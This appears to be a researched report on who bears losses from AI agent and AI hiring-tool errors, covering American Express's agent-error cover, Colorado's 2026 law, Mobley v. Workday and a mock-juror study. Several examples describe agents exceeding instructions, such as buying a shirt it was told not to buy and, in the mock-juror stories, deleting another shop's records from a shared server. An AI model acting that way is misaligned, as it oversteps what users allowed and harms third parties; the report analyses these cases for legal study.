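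Liability is also uncertain in Britain and the European Union. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the lawyer David Tilbury said there was no guidance on how to allocate liability when an AI agent is involved, so it was unclear who would be responsible if an agent ordered too much, paid the wrong merchant or misread an instruction. He recommended that contracts define when an agent acts for the consumer and how the parties share losses.

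British and EU payment rules require "strong customer authentication". The payer must prove her identity with at least two independent elements, drawn from something she knows (such as a password), something she has (a phone) and something she is (a fingerprint). She must also be aware of the amount and the payee. Tilbury thinks an agent could reuse a consumer's earlier authentication, or the consumer could approve a list of trusted merchants in advance, but either method would remove a chance to notice a mistake.

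If the traveller instead had to approve each payment on her phone, she could stop one to an unknown seller or one for $12,000. But a request to pay $1,200 to a familiar airline would look correct, because it would show the amount and the payee but not the connection.

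## The card company pays: American Express's promise to cover agent errors

When a shopping agent makes a mistake and the merchant has done nothing wrong, payment law generally leaves the loss with the consumer or the merchant. On 14 April 2026 American Express offered to bear some of these losses. It promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by "AI agent error" if they had authorised a registered agent to make the purchase. The agent must also have sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a record of what the customer asked for and confirmed.

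Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, gave Digital Commerce 360 the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and an agent that buys a non-refundable red pair. American Express would credit the customer. Gebb said it would also back the merchant, which implies that it would not recover the money through a chargeback.

### What counts as an error

The summary terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* define an agent error as a purchase that deviates from the authenticated intent. The terms cover American credit cards that the company issues itself. The customer must first try to return the purchase, if possible. The company would then refund the full price and other reasonable charges caused directly by the error. It may refuse claims that are fraudulent or rest on subjective instructions, such as a request for the "best" product.

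The Consumer Bankers Association illustrates what agents do with the example of a parent who asks for the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. If the agent pays $700, the parent has a good claim because anyone can check the limit, but she probably has no claim if it buys a slow laptop for $450.

The traveller with the one-hour connection would probably get nothing either, because her $1,200 ticket met every instruction she gave. The promise covers an agent's failure to follow instructions, but not a poor choice that the instructions allowed. If she had asked for at least two hours between flights and the agent had ignored her, the loss would qualify.

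### Has it started?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the cover has begun. American Express says it will apply "in the future" and that full terms and a list of registered agents will follow. It reserves the right to change the terms at any time. The company has published no claims data, so outsiders cannot tell how often agents err or how strictly it would judge claims.

The payment system behind the promise is already in use. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) describes it as the first service to use American Express's new kit for agent developers. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (Newsroom America, 2026) says users keep their cards' existing protections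 in eligible disputes with businesses, for example over a defective item. A defective item is the merchant's failure, so this protection doesn't help someone whose agent ordered the wrong thing.

Agent error is also harder to define when the customer approves the final cart, because the summary terms do not specify whether her intent means her original request or the cart she approved. If it means the request, she can claim for red shoes she approved herself, but if it means the cart, she has no claim.

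The cover would matter more for purchases that nobody approves just before payment. Gebb expects customers to tell an agent to buy something if its price falls within the next month. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects users to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time.

### From registration to the cart

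The scheme would collect evidence in five steps, which Gebb described to Digital Commerce 360. The last column applies them to the red shoes.

| Step | What American Express would receive | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registration | An ID for the agent | Whether the cover applies to this agent |
| Account enablement | The customer's enrolment of her card with the agent | Whether she let this agent use the card |
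| Purchase intent | Her confirmed request for green shoes | Whether the purchase deviates from it |
| Payment credentials | A charge to a substitute card number issued for the agent | Whether the agent made the payment |
| Cart context (optional) | The items in the merchant's cart | Whether the agent ordered red shoes or the merchant sent the wrong pair |

If the customer asked for green shoes and the agent put red ones in the cart, the agent made the mistake and American Express pays. If the cart contains green shoes but the merchant sends red ones, the merchant made the mistake and the customer can use the ordinary dispute process. If she asked only for shoes and got red ones, nobody deviated from her instructions.

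American Express therefore needs the optional cart record to tell the agent's mistakes from the merchant's. A merchant has good reason to share it if it filled the order correctly, but not if it sent the wrong pair. American Express could count a missing cart record against the merchant, but small shops without the necessary software would then lose disputes they deserved to win.

### What a signed record can prove

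*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from her account, the agent's provider has a record of her instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

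He proposes that the provider convert each instruction into specific limits, ask the user to approve them and sign the result digitally. Every company involved would store the same reference number for the task. The signature would let them verify who issued the record and whether anyone had altered it. If the retailer checked the limits at checkout, it could also stop the forbidden purchase.

A signature cannot prove that the limits express what the user meant. In another example from the Consumer Bankers Association, a consumer asks for five apples and the agent buys five pounds, or about 20 apples. If the provider kept only a signed limit of "5 lb", the agent's purchase would match the record. Luitel would have the provider also keep the consumer's original words, so an investigator could find the mistake in converting them to a limit.

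A fingerprint does not prove that the consumer read what she approved. Goodwin advises providers to record what she reviewed, when she authorised it and under what conditions, and warns that a checkbox is not enough. Such a record would help to establish what was on her screen, but not how carefully she looked at it.

Even a perfect record of what happened does not determine who pays. Luitel makes this point about Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which carries evidence between companies but does not assign the loss. American Express's promise provides a rule for one kind of error, but applying that rule still requires evidence.

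### Why a card company might volunteer

When Kubinec asked about the cost of covering agent errors, Gebb answered that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more transactions to the network (*American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, 2026). He gave no figures. As a hypothetical example, if the average agent purchase is $60 and 0.2% of purchases are errors that the customer cannot return, covering these losses would cost an average of 12 cents per purchase across all agent purchases.

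If the company earns 30 cents on each purchase after its other costs, the cover reduces this to 18 cents. The promise pays for itself only if it increases the number of purchases by at least two thirds. If the error rate halves, an increase of 25% is enough. Purchases that customers would otherwise have made by hand with the same card do not count towards the increase, because the company would have earned the fee anyway.

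American Express is also unusually well placed to judge claims because it issues cards, runs the network and deals directly with merchants. A typical Visa or Mastercard dispute passes between the customer's bank and the merchant's bank. American Express also already employs people to handle disputes. Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 that of the other payment technology companies, "none of them answer the phone".

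A faulty update could still be expensive. Suppose the scheme handles 10 million purchases a year, with expected payouts of $1.2 million. If an update spoils half of a popular agent's 20,000 daily orders for three days, the wrong orders cost $1.8 million before any returns. A card company can limit the loss by refusing the agent's payments as soon as complaints arrive. A consumer or a single merchant would see only one bad order and have no reason to suspect the update.

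### Who would take less care

Customers who expect a refund have less reason to check their orders, but this hardly matters for small purchases. At $20 an hour, spending 30 seconds checking a $60 order costs a shopper about 17 cents of her time, more than the average of 12 cents she could save. At the same error rate, the average loss on a $1,200 ticket is $2.40. A five-minute check would cost $1.67, so it would be worthwhile for a customer without cover if it caught three quarters of the errors, but a customer with full cover has little financial reason to make it.

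The promise therefore suits the purchases agents make now better than those they may make later. An American Express executive quoted by Payments Dive said in April that people mainly used agent payments for repeat and low-value purchases, subscriptions and bills. The executive expected this to continue for 12 to 18 months. For expensive purchases, the company could require approval of the final cart or make the customer pay part of the loss.

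The exclusion of subjective requests may even make customers write more carefully, though only if they know the terms. A request for "really nice" shoes isn't covered, but one that specifies the colour, size and maximum price is.

Agent providers can often prevent their agents' mistakes at the lowest cost, but they seldom pay for those mistakes today, so the promise removes little of their existing incentive to prevent them. The promise could create a new incentive, since American Express would know how many claims each registered agent caused. On a million purchases of $60, an agent with a 1% rate of unrecoverable errors would cost American Express $600,000, compared with $60,000 for an agent with a 0.1% rate. American Express could charge the worse agent's provider for the difference or cancel the agent's registration.

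The threat of exclusion would put more pressure on a start-up than on OpenAI, because a card company that excluded ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, would lose purchases to its rivals. The summary terms also do not mention repayment by providers. Unless private contracts require repayment, the provider may still pay nothing, and the card company will bear the loss instead of the consumer.

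### Who would fund it

The merchant benefits if American Express pays for an error instead of reversing the sale. But customers must first try to return the purchase, so the benefit depends on the merchant's return policy. A shop that takes back the red shoes loses the $60 sale and has to restock them, while a shop that refuses all returns keeps the money. Merchants that see many agent purchases would have a reason to refuse more returns, and American Express would then pay for more errors that a return could have fixed.

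Card companies can also recover the cost through the fees they charge merchants. In the example, 12 cents is 0.2% of the price. If merchants raised their prices by that amount for everyone, people who never use an agent would help pay for those who do. But merchants may resist higher fees. OpenAI's earlier shopping service, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each sale, which they considered too expensive, according to Fortune (2026).

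The promise doesn't cover customers who use unregistered agents. Some people give an agent their card number, and banks disagree about whether to allow it. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks such purchases, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Registration lets a card company exclude careless agents, but it could also be used to exclude rivals. American Express plans to release its own agent, so it would decide which competitors could offer its guarantee.

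### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's rules require similar evidence. Goodwin says a company offering agent payments must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* adds that Visa ties each substitute card number to a particular agent. A provider that follows the rules will probably avoid Visa's fines, but its customers can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

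Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance on agent payments, and ChatGPT Wallet uses the same approval process for all three networks. The networks differ more clearly on who pays. A Mastercard spokesperson told Payments Dive that customers should expect the same fraud protection and dispute resolution whether a person or an agent makes the payment. That reassures customers about theft or failed deliveries, but not about an agent's own mistakes. Visa's chief executive, asked about American Express's promise, said only that Visa would adapt its rules as agent payments matured.

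### The case for private rules

The Consumer Bankers Association bases its case for private network rules on the history of payment cards. Card networks chose to free cardholders from all liability for unauthorised payments to encourage card use, and funded this protection with merchant fees. The association adds that an industry body could change its rules faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

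One proposal from the association's 2025 symposium would make certification a condition of access to the main payment networks. Certified agents would have to meet common standards and undergo audits, and the networks could restrict uncertified ones. A participant suggested state licences instead, but the association's paper notes that getting money-transmission licences in 49 states can take two years and cost $1 million or more. Few start-ups could afford similar licensing for agents.

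The paper concedes that the companies writing private standards may favour themselves over consumers, and that the standards need penalties to work. Another weakness is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when claims become expensive, as American Express could by changing its terms. By contrast, Congress would have to pass a law to remove the $50 cap on losses from a stolen credit card. Competition gives American Express some reason to keep its promise, provided that customers notice the difference between cards.

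Private rules also protect only payments made through the network. The association reports that crypto platforms and AI companies are building new payment systems, some of which may charge merchants less. Suppose a merchant pays $1.20 in card fees on a $60 purchase but only 10 cents on a new system, and offers a 50-cent discount for using the new one. An agent told to find the lowest price will take the discount. The shopper saves 50 cents but may lose the card network's protections.

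Some shoppers would accept that bargain for a $60 purchase, but fewer would for a $1,200 ticket. They can decide only if the agent asks them first. In the PYMNTS survey, 52% of consumers wanted to choose the payment method themselves when an agent was ready to make a $300 purchase.

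## Developer and deployer share by fault: Colorado's 2026 law

A 2026 Colorado law divides liability for discrimination by an AI screening tool between the developer that built the tool and the employer that used it, according to fault. When an applicant loses a job because of such discrimination, both companies have usually contributed to her loss. She has no guarantee like the one from American Express, which can refund a mistaken purchase without working out how much of the mistake was the agent provider's fault.

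### Which decisions the law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, prediction or recommendation about a person. Its rules apply when this output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The law would cover a program that ranks 300 applicants so that a recruiter reads only the top 20, but not a spell-checker. It does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use.

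The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay this date, but on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 in *A view from DC* (2026).

Colorado's 2026 law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the earlier act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April.

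The new law mostly requires companies to provide information. A developer must tell deployers what its tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail and how to monitor it. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain what part the tool played. That person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

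Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant who never received the required notice cannot sue over it. She can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and the new law's liability section applies to that claim. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two fifths of a full-time post for the enforcement work.

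### How the liability section works

Suppose a warehouse company in Denver uses a vendor's tool to rank applicants, and a 55-year-old woman proves that the ranking cost her a job because of her age. Her case would go through these steps:

1. She needs a claim under a state anti-discrimination law. Developers and deployers "may be held liable" in such a case, but the law also provides that it creates no new private right to sue. If existing Colorado law does not reach software vendors, a court will have to decide whether the new wording changes that.
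2. She has to get past the developer's intended-use limit. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and only if the tool materially influenced the decision.
3. The court divides fault between the developer and the employer. The statute gives no formula for this, and researchers have used mock jurors to study how people choose such percentages. The applicant's own conduct does not reduce her award unless existing law already allows it.
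4. She collects the money. The section does not create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law".
5. The two companies cannot undo the division by contract. If a term makes one of them cover the other's liability for its own discrimination, the term is void.

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's summary, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, describes the fourth step as fault allocation instead of joint and several liability. But although the statute adds no joint liability, it does not abolish any that discrimination law already permits, so an applicant could still argue for it. Colorado's legislators knew of the alternative, because an earlier bill would have made developer and deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation that resulted from using the system.

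The ban on indemnities has exceptions. A developer that gave its customer the required documents may still make the customer cover the cost of uses the developer did not intend. Both companies may buy insurance, and indemnities for other kinds of liability remain valid. Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, and California similarly bars defendants from blaming the machine.

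Suppose the court awards the applicant $500,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the employer.

| Situation | She recovers under several liability | She recovers under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| The employer is insolvent | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| The developer is insolvent | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| The employer is insolvent and used the tool in a way the developer never intended | $0 | $0 |

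The employer's insolvency costs her $350,000 under several liability, but under joint and several liability the developer bears that loss. In the last row, she cannot recover from the developer under either rule, because it is not liable.

The statute also does not specify whether a court may assign fault to a developer that nobody has sued. If a court may do so, an applicant who sues only the employer could lose 30% of her award. She would be safer suing both, but she would need a legal basis for suing the vendor.

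### The vendor as the employer's agent: Mobley v. Workday

The best-known attempt to find such a route is a federal case in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a company that sells hiring software, and received no offers. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another application was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers that had turned him down.

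Federal law prohibits discrimination by employers, and the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, but Judge Rita Lin (2024) ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She held that this was so whether a person or a program carried out the function. She rejected Mobley's separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the vacancies himself.

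At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject every graduate of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin concluded that Congress had included agents in the definition of "employer" to close this kind of gap.

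The ruling does not cover every software company. In one of Lin's examples, an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent because its program, unlike a tool that recommends some candidates and rejects others, takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

Lin was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent.

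In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) says Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, has backed him. People of Color in Tech (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss newer claims, including one for disability discrimination. Workday calls the claims false, and no court has yet found that its software discriminated against anyone.

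On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability could include millions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer turns on and configures the features and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

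Colorado's division of fault covers state discrimination law and leaves federal remedies unchanged, so it would not apply to claims like Mobley's. If Mobley wins, a Colorado applicant might be able to sue the vendor under federal law as an "employer" in its own right, without proving that the hiring company used the tool as the vendor intended.

### What each company can control

Workday's argument about its customers is partly about control, which also matters under Colorado's law. A hiring tool's developer chooses the training data, tests the model and decides when to update it. The employer decides which features to use, what the job requires, how high a score an applicant needs and whether a person reads the rejected applications.

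Discrimination can depend on both the developer's and the deployer's choices. Suppose a model gives older applicants slightly lower scores than equally qualified younger ones, and an employer receives 1,000 applications from each group.

| Employer's cutoff | Younger applicants who pass | Older applicants who pass | Older applicants' chance relative to younger ones' | Applications to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
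| Low | 900 | 840 | 93% | 1,740 |
| High | 200 | 130 | 65% | 330 |

The model has the same flaw in both rows, but the flaw does much more damage when the employer uses the high cutoff. With the low cutoff, the employer would have to read 1,410 more applications, which would cost $7,050 at $5 each. If the developer could correct the scores for $200,000 a year and has 1,000 customers, the repair would cost $200 per customer, making the developer the least-cost avoider.

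The answer changes if the employer told the tool to favour people who resemble its current staff, most of whom are in their twenties. The developer may know nothing about the staff, and the employer could easily withdraw the instruction. Sometimes only the employer can see the problem, such as when a recruiter ignores good candidates whom the tool recommended.

The split of fault in the first case is not obvious from these facts. The developer could have removed the gap entirely by repairing the model, and the employer could have removed most of it by lowering the cutoff. A court might assign the developer 80% of the fault because its precaution was much cheaper, or 50% because the employer could also have prevented most of the harm.

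### The case for dividing the loss

The main argument for Colorado's rule is that each company pays for what it controls. If one party paid for everything, the other would have little reason to take care, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model of AI advice. A vendor that paid for everything would probably also charge careful employers more to cover the careless ones.

The ban on indemnities prevents the stronger party from using a contract to shift its share of an award to the weaker one. Without it, a large bank could refuse to buy a hiring tool unless the vendor agreed to pay the bank's share. In the $500,000 example, the vendor would owe the bank's $350,000 as well as its own $150,000, and the bank would have no financial reason to correct its cutoff. The ban also protects small customers from large vendors. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and a small one probably has little power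 to change a large vendor's standard terms.

Colorado already has a similar rule for construction contracts, which generally cannot make one company cover another's negligence (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*). The legislature expected the rule to make insurance easier to obtain and workplaces safer.

The law still lets the bank demand a lower price in return for bearing its own liability. The discount is the same however the bank behaves, so the bank still saves money by avoiding discrimination. An indemnity would remove that saving. This is a reason to restrict indemnities even if businesses should generally be free to decide between themselves who carries a risk, and even though a vendor with hundreds of customers might be better at insuring against discrimination claims than any one of them.

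The ban will affect both existing and new agreements. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

### Proof, insolvency and diluted incentives

Dividing fault is expensive. Mobley filed his case in 2023, and the parties are still arguing about whether Workday's features scored most of the people who joined the case. Workday says there is no evidence that they did, that the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

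Workday also points out that the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who got the job have little reason to join the lawsuit. Its members would report rejections from both groups even if the software were biased. A better test would compare the hiring rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features, which would require the missing data on age.

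Colorado's notices should make the first part of such a case easier. A rejected applicant will learn what role the tool played and can ask for its name, version and developer. Both companies must keep records for three years. But the applicant will still have to prove discrimination, and the companies will then have reason to fight over their shares of the fault. In the example, shifting 20 percentage points of fault moves $100,000 of liability from one company to the other, so each might sensibly spend $60,000 on experts. When both can pay, the applicant has to wait for this dispute to finish and gains nothing from it.

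Insolvency is a more serious objection for the victim. An applicant does not choose the employer's software and cannot check whether the employer is insured. The vendor chose its customer and could have asked for proof of insurance, so it seems fairer for the vendor to bear the risk that the customer cannot pay. But the vendor would then pay for harm caused by settings it never saw, and might stop selling to small or new businesses. Requiring deployers to carry insurance would protect applicants without making the vendor pay for its customers' faults, but Colorado's law does not do this.

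Smaller shares can also weaken the incentive to take precautions. Suppose the $200,000 repair would prevent one $500,000 award each year. A developer that expects to pay 30% of the award would save only $150,000, so it doesn't make the repair. Courts can avoid this by assigning a much larger share to a developer that omitted a cheap precaution. At any share above 40%, the repair would save the developer more than it costs. But developers will respond only if they can predict the larger share, and courts haven't yet issued any decisions to base a prediction on.

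### Does "intended use" reward narrow manuals?

A developer can limit its liability by describing its product narrowly. Suppose a vendor writes in its manual that its scores are only for organising applications and that nobody should reject a candidate because of them, but knows that busy recruiters will do so anyway. If courts looked only at the manual, the vendor could sell the tool and owe nothing for the resulting rejections.

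The statute's wording makes this harder, because a use counts if the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for it. A vendor that advertises faster rejections has marketed the tool for that purpose, regardless of what is in the manual. Mobley's complaint quotes a claim on Workday's website that its software could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", where "dispositioning" includes rejecting. Such evidence would probably matter more than a disclaimer.

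The limit gives more protection to the developer of a general-purpose model. The developer can prohibit using the model for hiring decisions in its usage policy, never advertise that use, and leave the employer liable when a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five. This is reasonable if the developer cannot tell what its customers are doing, but harder to defend if it could easily detect such requests and chose not to.

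### The dispute over the rules

Business groups and privacy advocates still disagree about how broadly the law will apply. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 and published an interim draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft go beyond the statute and that the state has not estimated the cost to businesses. He wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw notes that this would not bind later enforcement decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology and banking groups.

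The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay want stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing in October.

The draft would presume in some circumstances that a tool materially influenced a decision, and the Chamber wants to narrow that presumption. The liability section uses the same term and makes a developer liable only if its tool had that influence. Narrowing the presumption could therefore make it harder for a rejected job applicant to recover from the developer, and could leave her with only the employer to sue.

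## How people divide the blame: an experiment with mock jurors

Colorado's law requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer but gives no formula for setting the percentages. In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues examined how Americans choose such percentages when part of the blame seems to belong to the software. An AI system cannot pay, so any share of the fault a juror would have given it has to go to someone else.

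The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 199 American adults online as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four short stories. In every story, a victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used a generative AI system and the deployer, which had also developed it.

| Story | What happens | Judgments that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan posts fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to extract a ransom from her husband | 15.6% |
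| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows a friend's AI-written diet, along with the friend's own advice to fast | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces excerpts for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI agent asked to fix a restaurant's slow website deletes another shop's records from a shared server | 37.1% |

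Participants first learned a simplified negligence test based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability. They then divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Next, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and divided the fault a third time, while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

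### Blaming the software

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36.3%) put some fault on the AI system at least once. They did so mostly in the manuscript and data-loss stories, where the deployer's product had contributed to the harm. People who thought AI systems could plan or have feelings were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

Some participants saw the AI as largely independent of its deployer. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's records and thought the deployer deserved no separate blame, because the deployer "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but jurors may still blame it without being prompted.

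### Where the AI's share goes

Three participants began with the same division in the manuscript story: 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They then handled the AI's 15% differently.

| Second division (victim, deployer, user) | Victim's award | What the victim collects if the user cannot pay, under several liability | The same, under joint and several liability |
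|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The participant who chose 10, 55 and 35 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The one who chose 12, 47 and 41 scaled up the other parties' shares proportionally to total 100%. The choice of 25, 30 and 45 cost the author $15,000 compared with giving the AI's whole share to the deployer, even if both defendants could pay.

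Participants had put some fault on the AI in 97 of the judgments that passed the checks. In 71 of those (73%), the deployer did not absorb all of that fault. The rest went to the user alone in 31 judgments, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

Whether this is a problem depends on how much of the AI's share the deployer should absorb. If the AI is like an employee, the deployer should absorb all of it. If the AI is like a bankrupt third party, it is reasonable to scale up everyone else's share, and Nguyen and colleagues note that American law commonly does this when a defendant is insolvent. By that more lenient standard, the victim's or the user's share rose too much in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The employee comparison seems better because a deployer chooses to release its AI system and profits from it, whereas defendants don't usually choose the insolvent party whose share they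 must cover.

The experiment also cannot show that removing the AI caused all of these changes. Every participant divided the fault a second time without the AI, so there was no comparison group that did so with the AI still on the list. The participant who ended with 25, 30 and 45 lowered the deployer's share by ten points, which looks more like a change of mind about the deployer than a decision about where to put the AI's 15%.

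Percentages of fault are imprecise. Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have done so. When their answers were worse for one party than for another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when their answers were identical for two parties, the shares of fault were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. Some of these gaps are legitimate, because two parties with the same answers may still differ in how careless they were. But people seem much better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault, and the percentages determine how much each party pays.

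The participants were also unrepresentative of jurors, since all of them had at least a bachelor's degree. They worked alone from a paragraph of facts, whereas a real jury, such as the one that divided fault between Tesla and a driver after an Autopilot crash, hears witnesses and has to agree on a figure. Discussion might remove unusual divisions like 25, 30 and 45, or one confident juror might persuade the others to adopt them.

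### Do jurors adjust the figures to the money?

In states that bar victims with at least 50% of the fault from recovering damages, a victim with a $100,000 loss can recover $51,000 at 49% fault but nothing at 50%. Two thirds of the participants learned a rule with such a threshold before they divided the blame for the last time, and the rest learned only rules without one.

Few participants crossed a threshold after seeing the amounts of money involved. Participants who knew about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%), nine times in the victim's favour. The others, who didn't know that the thresholds mattered, crossed the same points in 3 of 131 judgments (2.3%). No single rule had a statistically clear effect, but together the rules raised the proportion of outcomes favourable to the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6.

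According to Nguyen and colleagues, none of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned the legal rule or its effect on the award when explaining the change. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the point at which it could owe the whole award, and justified this by assuming that the deployer had assured the editor his data was safe, though the story contained no such assurance. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called this "a small adjustment".

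Real juries appear to respond more strongly. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) analysed 823 American verdicts from 2001 and 2005. Juries found victims more than 50% at fault in 7.6% of cases in states where that finding bars recovery, compared with 21.9% in states where victims recover something whatever their share of the fault.

Part of the gap must come from victims who expected to lose and never went to trial. But juries in states with a bar were also more likely to set the victim's share between 40% and 50%, doing so in 40.4% of cases compared with 28.1% in states without one. If the absence of those victims were the only difference, the 28.1% would have risen to about 33%. The rest of the increase suggests that juries lowered some victims' shares so that they could still recover damages. Nearly all of these juries probably knew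 about the bar, since most of the states require or allow judges to explain it.

Participants in the experiment had less reason and less opportunity to do the same. They had already committed to a figure, and the survey reminded them of it, whereas a real jury usually learns the rule before choosing any percentages. The comparable rule in the experiment bars victims whose share of the blame reaches 50%. Only 27 of the 69 judgments under that rule began with the victim's share between 50% and 70%, where a modest cut could have saved the claim. Three of those 27 moved below 50%, which is not especially rare.

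### Would joint and several liability help?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users of generative AI when their combined carelessness causes a single accidental harm. They cite Nevada as a precedent because it generally applies several liability in negligence cases but keeps joint and several liability for spills of toxic substances.

Their data only partly support the proposal, which would help when blame moves to a user who cannot pay. With the 25, 30 and 45 division, the author would collect $75,000 instead of $30,000. But he would not recover the $15,000 he lost when his own share of the blame rose, and the researchers concede that the rule does nothing when blame moves to the victim alone.

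The larger problem in this example is the user's inability to pay. If the deployer owed only its own share, the author would collect just $55,000 of his $90,000 award from it, even with the AI's whole share added to the deployer's. The argument for joint and several liability therefore depends mainly on how often users cannot pay, which the experiment did not measure.

Its evidence that jurors would not abuse the rule is also limited. In 58 judgments, participants gave the deployer no fault before they learned that even 1% could make it liable for everything. After learning this, they changed only two of those judgments to give it some fault. But the stories left out the fact that the user had no money, so participants had little reason to assign fault to an innocent deployer. A juror who can see that the user is a pensioner and the deployer a large corporation may behave differently.

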